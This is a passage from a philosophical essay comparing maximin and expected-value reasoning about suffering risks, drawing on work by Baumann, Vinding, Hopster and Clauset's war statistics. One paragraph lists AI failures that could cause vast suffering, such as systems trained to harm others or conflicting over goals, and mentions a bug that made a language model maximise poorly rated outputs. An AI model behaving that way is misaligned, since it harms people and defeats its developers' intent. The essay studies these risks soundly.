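Ruth could answer that physics sets a limit. A civilisation can reach only so much matter and energy, so it can run only so many digital minds for so long. This is reasonable, but it relies on current physics and on guesses about how much suffering a given amount of computation could produce. Suppose she is 99.9 per cent confident that there is a limit. Maximin does not depend on how confident she is, so the unlimited case still counts, even at 0.1 per cent. She can use the rule only if she can exclude that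 case entirely.

### Which futures count as possible?

Hansson thinks that anyone who uses maximin must exclude far-fetched scenarios, and that it is difficult to find a principled way to decide which scenarios those are. Turner and Hartzell raise a similar difficulty about how much evidence it takes for something to count as a threat. If the standard is very low, every activity counts as a threat, including every precaution, but if it is very high, the precautionary principle no longer applies in the uncertain cases that made people want it.

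Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic already relies on some idea of how likely they are. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, accepts this and reads Gardiner's condition that probabilities be missing as requiring only that they be unclear. For instance, scientists might be able to put the chance that an ice sheet is already unstable between 1 and 18 per cent.

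To decide whether a threat is realistic, Hopster multiplies the probability that the evidence suggests by the probability that the evidence is sound. If a forecast gave the Worst future a 1 per cent chance, and we thought the forecasting method had a one in 1,000 chance of being sound, the result would be one in 100,000. We would then have to decide whether that was high enough to take seriously. This is a reasonable way to screen out paranoid fears, but it means using probabilities to decide what goes into the table before applying a rule that ignores them.

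Critics object that this makes decisions depend too much on where the cut-off lies. With a cut-off of one in a million, Ruth would not react if *p* fell from 9 per cent to 1.1 in a million, but would move all her money to Broad if it then fell to 0.9 in a million.

Hopster replies that the cut-off separates evidence that justifies precautions from evidence that doesn't, and that some cases are clear even if the boundary is vague. For example, the risk that the West Antarctic ice sheet will collapse justifies precautions, while the fear that 5G telephone networks will ruin people's health does not. This is a fair answer for climate policy, where scientists know a good deal about which outcomes are realistic. It helps less with digital minds, because people who have thought about the subject disagree about whether such minds could suffer at all.

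Hopster's test also requires a fixed outcome, the worst that one can realistically expect. In one of the paper's illustrations, the North Sea rises by at most one or two metres this century, and predictions of a larger rise are too grandiose to take seriously. Nobody can yet set a similar upper limit on far-future suffering, so it is unclear which outcome Ruth should test.

Even a qualified defence of maximin can depend partly on how likely the worst cases are. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but thinks it attractive in a few kinds of situation. In one, the worst cases are very bad and "not improbable", so ordinary cost-benefit analysis might also favour eliminating them.

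### Ranking likelihoods without measuring them

Ruth might accept that likelihood matters but deny that she can put a number on *p*. She could use a rule that only requires her to judge which of two options is more likely to end in catastrophe. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, examines one that Martin Peterson formulated in 2006. The rule is to prefer the option less likely to lead to a "fatal" outcome, meaning one bad enough to count as catastrophic. It applies only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad, their likelihoods are not negligible, and the difference between them is large enough.

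This rule could favour the Prevention programme, as long as a 1 per cent chance of the Worst future is more than negligible. It also covers actions that might backfire. Stefánsson imagines a policymaker considering solar geoengineering to cool the planet. Without precise figures, she might still judge that it would lower the likelihood of a climate catastrophe by more than it would raise the likelihood of some unforeseen disaster. A donor could judge the Prevention programme in the same way, though perhaps with less confidence.

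The requirement that the difference be large enough keeps the rule from sacrificing every ordinary benefit for a minute gain in safety. However, it can make preferences go round in a circle. Suppose the rule ignores differences of less than 0.08 percentage points, and consider three policies:

- Policy A has a 1.00 per cent chance of catastrophe and large ordinary benefits.
- Policy B has a 0.95 per cent chance and somewhat smaller benefits.
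- Policy C has a 0.90 per cent chance and smaller benefits still.

The difference in risk between A and B is too small to count, so the rule ranks A above B for its greater benefits. It ranks B above C for the same reason. But C is safer than A by 0.10 points, which does count, so the rule ranks C above A. Stefánsson proves that a rule of this kind must produce such cycles, given a weak assumption about trading catastrophic risk against ordinary goods and one technical condition.

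One could instead ignore any risk of catastrophe below a fixed level. This avoids the circles, but projects that each fall below the level may exceed it together. A foundation that ignores risks below 0.5 per cent could approve a hundred projects that each add 0.01 percentage points, and so add one percentage point in total. To avoid this, it would have to assess everything it will ever fund in a single decision, which Stefánsson says is not feasible. Hansson similarly warns that, under maximin itself, "local cautiousness may add up to global incautiousness".

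Stefánsson accepts that a defender of precaution could respond by dropping one of the conditions that cause the trouble. Ruth might decide to accept some circular preferences, for example. But by adopting a rule of this kind, she has already given up the claim that she can choose without knowing anything about how likely the Worst future is.

### Why maximin can favour extinction

Ruth answered Bostrom by ranking the Worst future below extinction, but this ranking leads to another objection. Suppose pressing a button would painlessly end all life everywhere, with no chance of failure. There would then be no more suffering. Every other option leaves some chance of the Worst future, so its worst outcome is 1,000,000 units, or 900,000 with the Targeted programme. Under maximin, we should therefore press the button, even if *p* were one in a trillion and every other possible future were wonderful.

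Critics use this as a counterexample. If a rule recommends ending everything to avoid a one-in-a-trillion danger, they say, something must be wrong with the rule. (The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that some risk-averse rules that do use probabilities can favour extinction too.)

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another, even stricter rule of Peterson's, from 2003. It excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below some fixed level. If the Worst future is below that level, the rule excludes doing nothing and every programme in the example, leaving only the button.

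No such button exists, and a real attempt to end humanity might fail and leave the survivors in a much worse world. If it succeeded, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, or a civilisation from elsewhere might spread into the space that humans would have occupied. Any of these could lead to a future of vast suffering. The worst outcome of the attempt would therefore be at least as bad as the worst outcome of doing nothing, with the suffering caused by the attempt added to it, so maximin would rank the attempt below doing nothing.

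So maximin does not recommend trying to cause extinction, but this has nothing to do with the value of the lives that would be lost. The attempt would at best make the Worst future less likely, and under maximin that does not count in its favour, just as it did not count in favour of the Prevention programme.

If Ruth switches to the rule that compares likelihoods, she loses this protection. Suppose she believed that causing extinction would cut the chance of the Worst future from 1 per cent to 0.001 per cent. If she didn't count extinction as a fatal outcome, the rule would favour causing it. If she did count it, but as less bad than the Worst future, the rule wouldn't apply, because it compares only outcomes that are equally bad. She could hold, as most people would, that killing people is wrong whatever it might prevent. But neither rule contains that principle, so it would have to come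 from her ethics.

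## When do a few terrible futures make up most expected suffering?

Omar, the donor who reasons from expected suffering, can count a lower chance of the Worst future as a benefit, which Ruth can't do under maximin. But he needs some idea of that chance. His argument depends on tail dominance, the claim that a small fraction of possible futures accounts for most expected suffering. In the three-futures example, the claim holds only for some values of *p*. The table gives each future's contribution to expected suffering before anyone funds a programme.

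| *p* | Ordinary future | Bad future | Worst future | Worst future's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 90 | 10,000 | 99% |
| 0.001 | 9 | 99 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 99.9 | 100 | 48% |
| 0.000001 | 9 | 100 | 1 | 0.9% |

The Worst future holds a thousand times as much suffering as the Bad one, so the two contribute equally when the Worst future is a thousand times less likely, which happens near *p* = 0.0001. At one in a million, the Worst future is no less terrible, but the Bad future accounts for more than 90 per cent of expected suffering. To establish tail dominance, Omar therefore needs at least rough estimates of both how much suffering a future would contain and how likely it is.

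### Measuring the concentration

In *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, Tobias Baumann calls the claim the extreme outcome dominance hypothesis. The worst futures' share of expected suffering is S<sub>α</sub>/S<sub>1</sub>, where S<sub>α</sub> is the expected suffering from the worst futures, up to a combined probability of α, and S<sub>1</sub> is the total for all futures. Baumann suggests looking at the worst 1, 5 or 10 per cent. One could ask whether the worst 1 per cent accounts for more than half of expected suffering, the test already mentioned, or whether the worst 5 per cent accounts for more than 80 per cent. He admits these thresholds are arbitrary.

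He also suggests the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 when everyone has the same income and close to 1 when one person has nearly everything. For suffering, the formula is

G = (2/S<sub>1</sub>) ∫ S<sub>α</sub> dα − 1,

where the integral runs from α = 0 to α = 1. Baumann would count a value of at least 0.75 as support for the hypothesis. For comparison, he puts the coefficient for global income between 0.61 and 0.68.

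These tests can disagree. When *p* is one in a million, the worst 1 per cent of futures accounts for 10 per cent of expected suffering and the worst 5 per cent for 46 per cent, so the example fails both share tests. Yet its Gini coefficient is 0.82, because the Bad future has a tenth of the probability and nine-tenths of the expected suffering. A high Gini coefficient means that suffering is unequally spread, but the inequality need not come from the most extreme futures, which are the ones Omar cares about.

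The 1 per cent test also gives an odd result when the Worst future is more likely. If *p* is 0.05, the Worst future contributes 99.9 per cent of expected suffering, but the worst 1 per cent of futures contributes only 20 per cent, because the Worst future now takes up 5 per cent of the probability. That is no reason for Omar to worry less. Tail dominance requires terrible futures to be rare. If they are common enough, expected suffering can come almost entirely from them without being concentrated in a tiny tail.

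### Final outcomes and world states

Before sorting the futures, we have to decide what counts as one. Baumann thinks complete histories of the universe, the obvious choice, may be the wrong futures to compare when deciding what to do, because their total suffering depends on things like the size of the universe and whether we live in a simulation. Our ignorance about those questions could by itself make the distribution of suffering across futures extremely unequal.

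Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a civilisation can spread through a million times as much space as we think, and that this would lead to a million times as much suffering. Suppose also that our civilisation is equally likely to become cooperative or hostile, and that a hostile one causes three times as much suffering. The worst 1 per cent of complete histories are then the ones with the extra space, and they account for 99.99 per cent of expected suffering. But this doesn't help Omar choose what to prevent, since a hostile civilisation is three times as bad as a cooperative one with or without the extra space.

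Baumann's alternative is to list possible states of the world at a particular time, such as when civilisation has settled into a steady state. A description might include which values are powerful, how far the main actors cooperate and what technology can do. We then estimate, from what we know today, how much suffering would follow from each state. The example has only two such states. The hostile one has a probability of one half and accounts for 75 per cent of expected suffering, so the extreme tail disappears and the worst 1 per cent accounts for only 1.5 per cent of the total.

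How concentrated expected suffering is also depends on the date at which we compare futures. Baumann mentions the world in 100 or 200 years as another possible reference point. The suffering we expect from an earlier state is an average over the later states it could lead to, and averaging can only make the distribution more even. Suppose political institutions a century from now are equally likely to be sound, making *p* 0.0005, or weak, making it 0.0015. Expected suffering is about 609 units if they are sound and 1,608 if they are weak. Weak institutions, which have a probability of one half, therefore account for 73 per cent of expected suffering. If we compare final futures instead, an outcome with a probability of one in a thousand accounts for 90 per cent of the same expected suffering.

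Both descriptions are correct, but the first makes the problem look like one of strengthening institutions and the second like one of blocking a rare disaster. Omar should choose the description that matches what his money can affect, which for most projects today is probably the earlier state.

### Sums, products and runaway growth

Nobody can list every world state with its probability, so Baumann looks at the distributions that statisticians commonly use for other quantities, and at what produces them.

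When many independent factors add together, the total tends to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 20, the highest 1 per cent of cases accounts for about 1.5 per cent of the total. If suffering were distributed this way, Omar's argument would fail.

When many independent factors multiply, the result tends to follow a lognormal distribution, whose logarithm follows a bell curve. Baumann thinks this is a plausible model for future suffering. In the digital-labour scenario, total suffering is the number of minds, times the proportion who suffer, times the intensity of their suffering, times its duration. If three of those factors are ten times as high as usual, the total is a thousand times as high. The spread of a lognormal distribution depends on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. About two-thirds of cases lie within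 a factor of 2.7 of the median when σ is 1, within a factor of 7.4 when it is 2, and within a factor of 20 when it is 3.

A Pareto distribution, or power law, can result from growth that feeds on itself until something stops it. Suppose a harm doubles every decade, but each decade there is a 75 per cent chance that someone stops it before it doubles. One harm in four then reaches at least twice its original size, one in 16 reaches four times, and one in 64 reaches eight times. Because each doubling in size makes the harm four times as rare, this is roughly a Pareto distribution with an index of 2, where the chance of exceeding an amount *x* is proportional to 1/*x*<sup>2</sup>. If the chance of stopping the harm is only 60 per cent, the index falls to about 1.3, which means the distribution has a heavier tail.

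The share of the total in the worst fraction α of cases is

Φ(σ − z<sub>α</sub>) for a lognormal distribution, and

α<sup>1 − 1/k</sup> for a Pareto distribution with index *k*.

z<sub>α</sub> is the number of standard deviations above the mean that marks off the top fraction α of a bell curve, which is 2.33 for the top 1 per cent. Φ(x) is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations from the mean. The Pareto formula applies only when the index *k* is above 1, because otherwise the expected amount is infinite. The Gini coefficient is erf(σ/2) for the lognormal distribution, where erf is the error function, and 1/(2*k* − 1) for the Pareto distribution.

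| Distribution | Share of worst 1% | Share of worst 5% | Share of worst 10% | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 9% | 26% | 39% | 0.52 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | 37% | 64% | 76% | 0.84 |
| Lognormal, σ = 3 | 75% | 91% | 96% | 0.97 |
| Pareto, index 2 | 10% | 22% | 32% | 0.33 |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 22% | 37% | 46% | 0.50 |
| Pareto, index 1.1 | 66% | 76% | 81% | 0.83 |

The worst 1 per cent accounts for more than half of the total only when a lognormal distribution's σ is above about 2.33 or a Pareto distribution's index is below about 1.18. Many distributions commonly called heavy-tailed don't meet either condition. Baumann says a lognormal distribution with σ = 2 would support the hypothesis, but although it has a high Gini coefficient, it fails both of his share tests.

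Knowing the type of distribution isn't enough either. Far enough out, a Pareto distribution always has a heavier tail than a lognormal one, yet the worst 1 per cent of futures makes up a larger share of expected suffering under a lognormal distribution with σ = 2 than under a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5.

### The evidence from war

War is the strongest real example of tail dominance that Baumann considers. American Scientist's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (2002) describes how the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson tried to count every death deliberately caused by another person between about 1820 and 1950. The two world wars killed about 36 million people, some 60 per cent of the total, but made up fewer than 1 per cent of the 315 conflicts on his list that killed at least about 300 people.

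Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested Richardson's ideas on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The sizes of the 51 largest fit a Pareto distribution with an index of about 0.53. (Clauset reports an exponent of 1.53, which is the index plus one.) The Second World War had 16.6 million battle deaths in these data, while the median war had 7,900.

In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, one of Baumann's sources, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) studied 565 conflicts over 2,000 years. Their estimate corresponds to an index of about 0.67. A war can't kill more people than are alive, so they put an upper limit on the distribution, which makes its average finite. If we simply cut it off at 7.2 billion, the world population in 2015, then among conflicts with over 25,000 deaths, the worst 1 per cent account for more than four-fifths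 of expected deaths. Cirillo and Taleb also find that the true average is at least 1.5 times the average of the recorded conflicts. A historical record can easily miss the largest possible events, which contribute a lot to the average.

Researchers disagree about whether war sizes follow a power law. *War Size Distribution* (González-Val, 2014) found strong support for one, with an index always below 1. *War size distribution* (González-Val, 2015) found only moderate support with a newer statistical method, and could not reject a lognormal distribution. *Is War Less Deadly?*, a chapter written for undergraduates, reports that Spagat, Fagan and van Weezel favour a lognormal distribution, while Cunen, Hjort and Nygård favour the inverse Burr, a distribution from actuarial science. The choice of distribution greatly affects predictions of wars larger than any on record, but it matters less for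 tail dominance, because a lognormal distribution with a large enough σ is also dominated by its worst cases.

In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) also help to explain how wars get so large. They followed yearly battle deaths in wars from 1946 to 2008 and found that the largest wars usually get that way by escalating, rather than by starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. In each further year of a war, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the yearly death toll will double and a 1 per cent chance that it will grow at least tenfold. Their simulations of wars between states produced too few large wars without escalation, but closely matched the historical sizes when they included rapid, repeated escalation.

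Very large civil wars tend to calm down, unlike wars between states. Clauset and colleagues suggest that a single country's population may limit the fighting, or that rebel groups can't keep mobilising people and money as states can. Civil wars therefore produce fewer extreme cases than the power law for wars between states would predict. So even if future suffering can grow by repeated multiplication, its distribution depends on whether anything slows the growth once the suffering is large. In the digital-labour scenario, rulers who profit from the work might keep expanding it for as long as they had energy and materials, so the suffering would grow more like a war between states.

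The war data are also limited because they show how deaths are spread over wars, whereas tail dominance concerns how suffering is spread over possible futures, each of which may contain many wars. Clauset estimates a 43 per cent chance that at least one war as deadly as the Second World War will begin in any given century. On that estimate, nearly half of possible centuries would contain such a war, so a century would need far more battle deaths than that to rank among the worst 1 per cent.

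### Disasters, crime and suffering today

The costs of natural disasters also have a heavy tail. *The Long Tail of Disaster* finds that, among the 125 costliest disasters, the cost roughly halves each time the rank doubles, so the fourth-costliest costs about half as much as the second. If the pattern were exact, the costliest would account for 18 per cent of the total and the top ten for just over half. But these shares depend on how many smaller disasters we include. If the same pattern continued down to the 10,000th disaster, the top 1 per cent (the 100 costliest) would account for 53 per cent of the total.

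Baumann thinks it is right to concentrate on severe disasters, but notes that people pay little attention to the most extreme ones they can imagine, such as an earthquake that kills half the population. This is weak evidence about which disasters account for most of the harm, since people may be neglecting the extreme ones. It does show that common sense supports focusing on severe disasters but not on the most extreme ones.

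Baumann thinks it isn't obvious whether the worst crimes do the most harm overall, since murder is far worse than theft but also far rarer. Police forces spend a large part of their resources, though not all, on the worst crimes. Richardson's figures support this caution. Quarrels that killed one to three people, most of them ordinary murders, caused 9.7 million deaths. This was about a sixth of his total, and the second-largest category after the world wars. A government that had concentrated on preventing medium-sized wars, because they seemed much worse than murders, would have had the wrong priorities.

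The closest comparison is the suffering that humans cause now. If factory farming were by far the largest source, that would support the idea that one or a few causes dominate. Baumann doubts that it is, because industrial fishing, insect farming and the incidental killing of animals may also cause enormous suffering. He notes that the two questions differ somewhat, since today's sources of suffering exist together in one world, while the hypothesis compares different possible worlds. He thinks they are probably related, because today's sources were once only possible scenarios.

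### Is the far future more extreme?

These examples lead Baumann to start from the view that worst cases usually deserve extra but not exclusive attention. He then considers why future suffering might be more concentrated.

One reason to think a few terrible futures make up most expected suffering is that most futures probably contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, so the worst could be many orders of magnitude worse. Baumann replies that wars and crimes also vary by many orders of magnitude. Another reason is that people have described specific ways extreme suffering could come about, such as threats by agents who would cause it deliberately to get what they want. Baumann thinks it very unlikely that anyone will carry out such threats on a large scale, and notes that people can tell equally detailed stories about a third world war. We are also more uncertain about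 which model of the future is right. That could leave room for tiny chances of enormous harm, but averaging over our uncertainty could also reduce the differences between world states. Baumann thinks it's unclear which effect is larger.

He concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, likewise supports a "moderate, but not an exclusive focus". This conclusion applies to world states judged in advance, but he thinks extreme cases are more likely to dominate the distribution of final outcomes.

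The conclusion is reasonable given how little anyone knows, but his own figures could support a stronger one. He doubts that expected suffering varies between world states by more than about six orders of magnitude, a factor of a million. If it does vary that much and follows the lognormal model he recommends, the tail could dominate, depending on how much of the probability lies within that range. If the range covers the middle 95 per cent of world states, σ is about 3.5 and the worst 1 per cent of states account for 88 per cent of expected suffering. If it covers 99.7 per cent, σ is about 2.3 and the share is 49 per cent. But if the middle 95 per cent of states cover only three orders of magnitude, the share drops to 29 per cent.

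Baumann leaves σ open, but Omar could try to estimate it from the factors that determine total suffering. If total suffering is the product of four independent factors, each with a σ of 1, their variances add to 4, so the total has a σ of 2 and the worst 1 per cent of futures account for 37 per cent of expected suffering.

The factors may well not be independent, though. Rulers who care little about digital minds might create more of them, treat them worse and keep them working for longer. If each pair of factors had a correlation of 0.5, σ would be about 3.2 and the share would rise to 80 per cent. The correlations could also be negative, for example if people tried harder to reduce suffering when they noticed a great deal of it. Omar could learn more by studying how the factors are correlated than by collecting more examples of heavy tails, since the correlations alone can determine whether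 his premise is true.

### Does a heavy tail favour narrow projects?

Even if Omar shows that suffering is concentrated in the worst futures, he still has to choose a project. Some altruists have argued that people should concentrate on a few rare, very bad scenarios because wars and natural disasters follow power laws. Vinding (2022), in *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, replies that a heavy tail supports a much weaker conclusion.

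Even in a heavy-tailed distribution, the top few per cent can hold less than half of the total. Vinding says that the top 1 per cent of earners in the United States received about 6 per cent of all income in 2019, and that it took the top 20 per cent to reach half. His figure for the top 1 per cent looks low. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), using a broad measure that includes capital gains, puts that group's share at 9 per cent in 1979 and 18 per cent in 2022, which is still far below half. US wealth is more concentrated. In 2007 the top 1 per cent owned 35 per cent of it and the next 4 per cent owned another 27 per cent, close to the shares in a lognormal distribution with σ = 2.

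Vinding says these comparisons do support paying less attention to the bottom of the distribution. The poorest 60 per cent of Americans held less than 5 per cent of the wealth, so a tax collector with few staff could ignore them. Similarly, when *p* is one in a thousand, Omar can almost ignore the Ordinary future, which has 90 per cent of the probability but less than 1 per cent of the expected suffering. Ignoring everything except the very worst is a much bigger step.

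The tail may also be diverse. The richest 1 per cent of Americans, for example, are more than three million people who made their money in many industries. Another of Vinding's examples is the Brown Corpus, a large collection of American English text. The word "the" makes up about 7 per cent of it, and 135 words, or 0.27 per cent of the distinct words, make up half. This distribution easily passes Baumann's 1 per cent test. But if 135 different sources of suffering made up half of the expected total, someone who worked on all of them would not have a narrow focus.

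Suppose the sources of future suffering were distributed like those words. A project that completely eliminated the largest source would reduce expected suffering by 7 per cent. A broad project that reduced each of the 135 largest sources by 15 per cent would reduce it by 7.5 per cent, even if it had no effect on the others. Completely eliminating a source is a lot to expect of a project, though reducing 135 of them by 15 per cent might be too.

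The worst futures may also be harder to influence. Suppose *p* is 0.00015, or 1.5 in 10,000. The Worst future then accounts for 58 per cent of expected suffering, so tail dominance holds. But the Targeted programme would reduce expected suffering by only 15 units, while the Broad programme would reduce it by about 22. To match that, the Targeted programme would have to reduce suffering in the Worst future by nearly 15 per cent rather than 10.

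Finally, Omar may have identified the wrong tail. Vinding compares finding the worst one to drawing the longest of a hundred tickets when our information about their lengths is largely speculative. We will probably pick the wrong one, and the worst source of future suffering may be something nobody has thought of yet. Suppose Omar thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that digital labour is the main danger. A narrow project that would reduce that danger by 10 per cent, but do nothing about any other, has an expected effect of reducing the main danger by 3 per cent. A broad project that would reduce the main danger by 4 per cent, whatever it is, is better.

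Vinding suspects that people make this mistake often, because they tend to treat their favourite hypothesis as certain. Another bias may work in the opposite direction, making the worst futures seem less worth working on than they are. Baumann notes that people feel it is more important to help ten victims out of ten than ten out of a hundred. They may therefore prefer reducing suffering from 10 units to zero over reducing it from 100 to 90, although both prevent the same amount.

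Vinding takes these points as a reason to give considerable weight to broad work, such as research on priorities and building a larger movement of people who want to reduce suffering. He suggests that such work could help with many dangers at once and reveal which are the worst, but he doesn't claim to have shown that it prevents more suffering than narrower work. A larger movement could spread its founders' mistakes as well as correct them, and if it learned that one preventable danger made up most expected suffering, it would have good reason to narrow its focus.

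Humanity might prevent suffering on a vast scale as well as cause it. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *S-risk impact distribution is double-tailed* considers the possibility that other civilisations will spread through space. If a crueller one would otherwise occupy the regions that humans could reach, human expansion might prevent a great deal of suffering. Reducing the risk of human extinction would then help prevent some extreme outcomes but make others more likely. Improving human values and cooperation looks good either way, because it makes humans less likely to cause vast suffering and more likely to do better than whoever would have taken their place.

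## Which argument do writers on suffering risks use?

The main published arguments for reducing s-risks, like Omar's, aim to reduce expected suffering. Several of the writers who make them accept that their case would fail if the probability were low enough. None of the writers adopts maximin, though some of their phrases sound like it.

The simplest way to tell which argument a writer is using is to look at how they treat a low probability. Ruth ignores the probability unless it is zero, while Omar treats a low one as a reason to spend his money elsewhere. It also helps to check whether the writer thinks it is progress to make a terrible future less likely, because under maximin it isn't.

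### An argument set up to fail

In a talk for newcomers, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk as *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel rejected the argument that the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, that s-risks are the worst risks, and that preventing s-risks is therefore the best thing to do. By "worst" he meant affecting the most beings, and each of them most severely. He said the argument fails because it leaves out how likely a risk is, how easily people can reduce it and how many are already trying. He did not claim that anyone had defended it.

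He described how to "articulate a probability distribution over how the future may unfold" and argued at length that s-risks are not much less likely than human extinction caused by AI. A speaker who relied on maximin would not have needed to do this. He also said that trying to reduce s-risks would make no sense if their probability were zero, but that is consistent with both maximin and expected value. Ruth would agree with it, since maximin also drops impossible states.

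Daniel also mentioned that someone might read the first premise as a value judgement, that there is a special reason to avert the worst outcomes whatever one expects to happen. This reading is close to Ruth's position. Daniel set it aside, saying that a purely value-based reading couldn't make the argument work by itself, although he thought a person's values could give them substantial or even decisive reasons to focus on s-risks.

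In their 2016 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define s-risks by comparison with expected future suffering, so the definition depends on probabilities. They compare reducing the risk of extinction to buying lottery tickets for possible futures. A few tickets are utopias, others hold great happiness with some serious suffering, and the worst hold suffering on an unprecedented scale. They think people who care most about suffering should try to ensure that "as few tickets as possible" contain terrible surprises.

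Suppose the future is drawn from a thousand equally likely tickets, ten of them terrible. The share of terrible tickets is the probability of a terrible future. Althaus and Gloor would count replacing nine of the ten with harmless tickets as a great success, but under maximin it would achieve nothing, because the tenth is as bad as before.

According to Althaus and Gloor, humanity's survival is a gamble worth taking only if the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is greater than the ratio at which one would accept suffering in exchange for happiness. If we expect 50 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, a person who thinks 10 units of happiness make up for one unit of suffering should want humanity to survive. A person who demands 100 should not, on this calculation alone, though Althaus and Gloor urge such people to cooperate with those who disagree.

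### DiGiovanni's three premises

The most systematic statement of the case is in DiGiovanni's guide, which finds three premises behind most arguments for prioritising s-risks:

1. Altruists should focus on the long-term future, because most of the beings they could affect will live then and because they can predictably do some good there.
2. Reducing expected intense suffering is a basic moral duty, and on several credible moral views it belongs among the top long-term priorities.
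3. The most effective way to do so, allowing for how much difference our efforts can make, is to try to avoid the worst plausible outcomes.

Critics of the first premise say that we can't tell which actions will reduce s-risks over such a long period. DiGiovanni replies that we may be able to influence which persistent state the world enters. A persistent state is one that lasts for a very long time once it begins. Suppose the world will settle into one of two lasting political orders, with a 50 per cent chance of each. The Worst future has a 2 per cent chance under the first and 0.5 per cent under the second. A campaign that lowers the chance of the first order to 40 per cent lowers the overall chance of the Worst future from 1.25 to 1.1 per cent.

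The campaigners only have to know which order is more dangerous and how to make it less likely, without forecasting everything that follows. DiGiovanni admits that even this may be very hard.

The second premise is partly moral and partly practical. Few people work on s-risks, so some of the best opportunities may still be open. Avoiding a catastrophe may also be easier than building a utopia, which needs many things to go right at once. For example, researchers commonly think it is very hard to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, but preventing the AI behaviour most likely to cause vast suffering might require solving only part of that problem.

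DiGiovanni acknowledges that if s-risks are relatively improbable, creating a flourishing future can take priority on some moral views, including classical utilitarianism, which weighs happiness and suffering equally.

### What the third premise needs

The third premise is the one that directs attention to the worst futures. DiGiovanni rests it on two claims about how future suffering is distributed:

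- (a) Large fractions of expected suffering come from a fairly small set of factors that people today can partly influence.
- (b) Moving the worst outcomes towards the median future would prevent many times more suffering than moving the median future towards one with none.

DiGiovanni explains (a) by comparing future suffering with mental illness. If most mental illnesses have no common cause, someone who wants to improve mental health may have to choose among many separate treatments. Similarly, if future suffering had thousands of unrelated sources, there might be no single event worth concentrating on.

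Several of the candidate factors involve AI. Training might favour systems that are willing to harm others, much as evolution produced vengeful people. Systems with different goals might fight, or harm each other's interests as a tactic. An attempt to give an AI good values might nearly succeed but leave it with a strong interest in suffering and the wrong attitude towards it. DiGiovanni mentions a harmless precedent at OpenAI, where a bug made a language model maximise the outputs that people rated poorly instead of minimising them.

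These examples illustrate the kind of factor that claim (a) requires, a single failure that could affect suffering over an enormous area, but they don't show what fraction of expected suffering such failures account for. Claim (a) is also weaker than tail dominance, because one factor can operate in many futures. Indifference to digital minds, for instance, might cause moderate suffering in likely futures and vast suffering in unlikely ones. If most of the expected suffering came from the likely futures, (a) could be true and tail dominance false. Omar would then have a good reason to work on indifference but not to concentrate on the worst cases.

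DiGiovanni gives two reasons for (b), which comes from Gloor's 2018 work. If no s-risk occurs, future people may well abolish most severe suffering without our help, since they will have better technology and perhaps wider moral concern. And even if today's suffering continued indefinitely, it would be small compared with what a civilisation spread across space could cause.

As stated, though, (b) compares amounts of suffering, not probabilities. In the three-futures example, removing all suffering from the Ordinary future, which is the median, would prevent 10 units, while turning the Worst future into the Ordinary one would prevent 999,990. So (b) is true in the example however small *p* is, and we have to multiply by the probabilities to see how strong a reason (b) gives for prioritising the worst futures.

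| Change | Suffering prevented if that future was coming | Expected reduction, *p* = one in a thousand | Expected reduction, *p* = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary future to no suffering | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Bad future to Ordinary | 990 | 98 | 99 |
| Worst future to Ordinary | 999,990 | 1,000 | 1 |

DiGiovanni separately adds the condition that the worst cases must be "not so extremely unlikely as to be practically irrelevant", so that expected suffering from s-risks is large. The guide also gives two reasons to suspect that they are very unlikely: there is no direct evidence of them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than causing suffering. Neither reason would matter to someone using maximin, which ignores probabilities.

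The table also shows a gap in (b). The strongest alternative to work on the Worst future is work on the Bad one, which is neither the median nor the worst. Preventing the Worst future does more good than perfecting the Ordinary future if *p* is above about nine in a million, but it does more good than preventing the Bad future only if *p* is above about one in 10,000. Comparing only the worst outcomes with the median could miss the moderately terrible futures, which may contain most of the preventable suffering.

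In his 2020 essay, Baumann adapts a model of Gloor's with three futures: one has no severe suffering, one has about as much as today, and in the third an s-risk occurs. He says that focusing on the worst case means believing that the gap between the second and third is so large that preventing the third matters most, "even when taking into account a lower probability". For example, if the third future contained a million times as much suffering as the second, it could be almost a million times less likely and still add more to the total expected suffering. He adds that one could instead try to reduce suffering in moderately bad futures.

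### What would change these writers' minds?

Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) was the first book on suffering risks (s-risks). Its publisher's page describes a focus on s-risks that are "both realistic and avoidable". Maximin would require only that their probability be above zero. According to Rozas's (2023) review, Baumann gives s-risks a probability of at least 0.001 and concludes that, given how much suffering is at stake, any plausible version of expected value theory makes preventing the worst outcomes one of our most important priorities.

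This is also the figure Omar started with, and at that value the Worst future accounts for 90 per cent of expected suffering in the example. Rozas objects that expected value theory could make an s-risk our first priority at any probability above zero, if the suffering were great enough. That objection belongs to the debate about tiny probabilities, but it shows that a critic of the book also took its argument to be about expected value.

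More recent texts leave even more room for a change of mind. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* invites people to join a six-week programme on s-risks beginning in February 2026. Baumann, who wrote it, says it would be "perfectly legitimate" for participants to conclude that s-risks are too unlikely, or too hard to influence, to be a top priority. He asks only that they first consider how such a future could come about and what might prevent it. Ruth could accept that the Worst future was unlikely but could not treat that as a reason to give it less priority.

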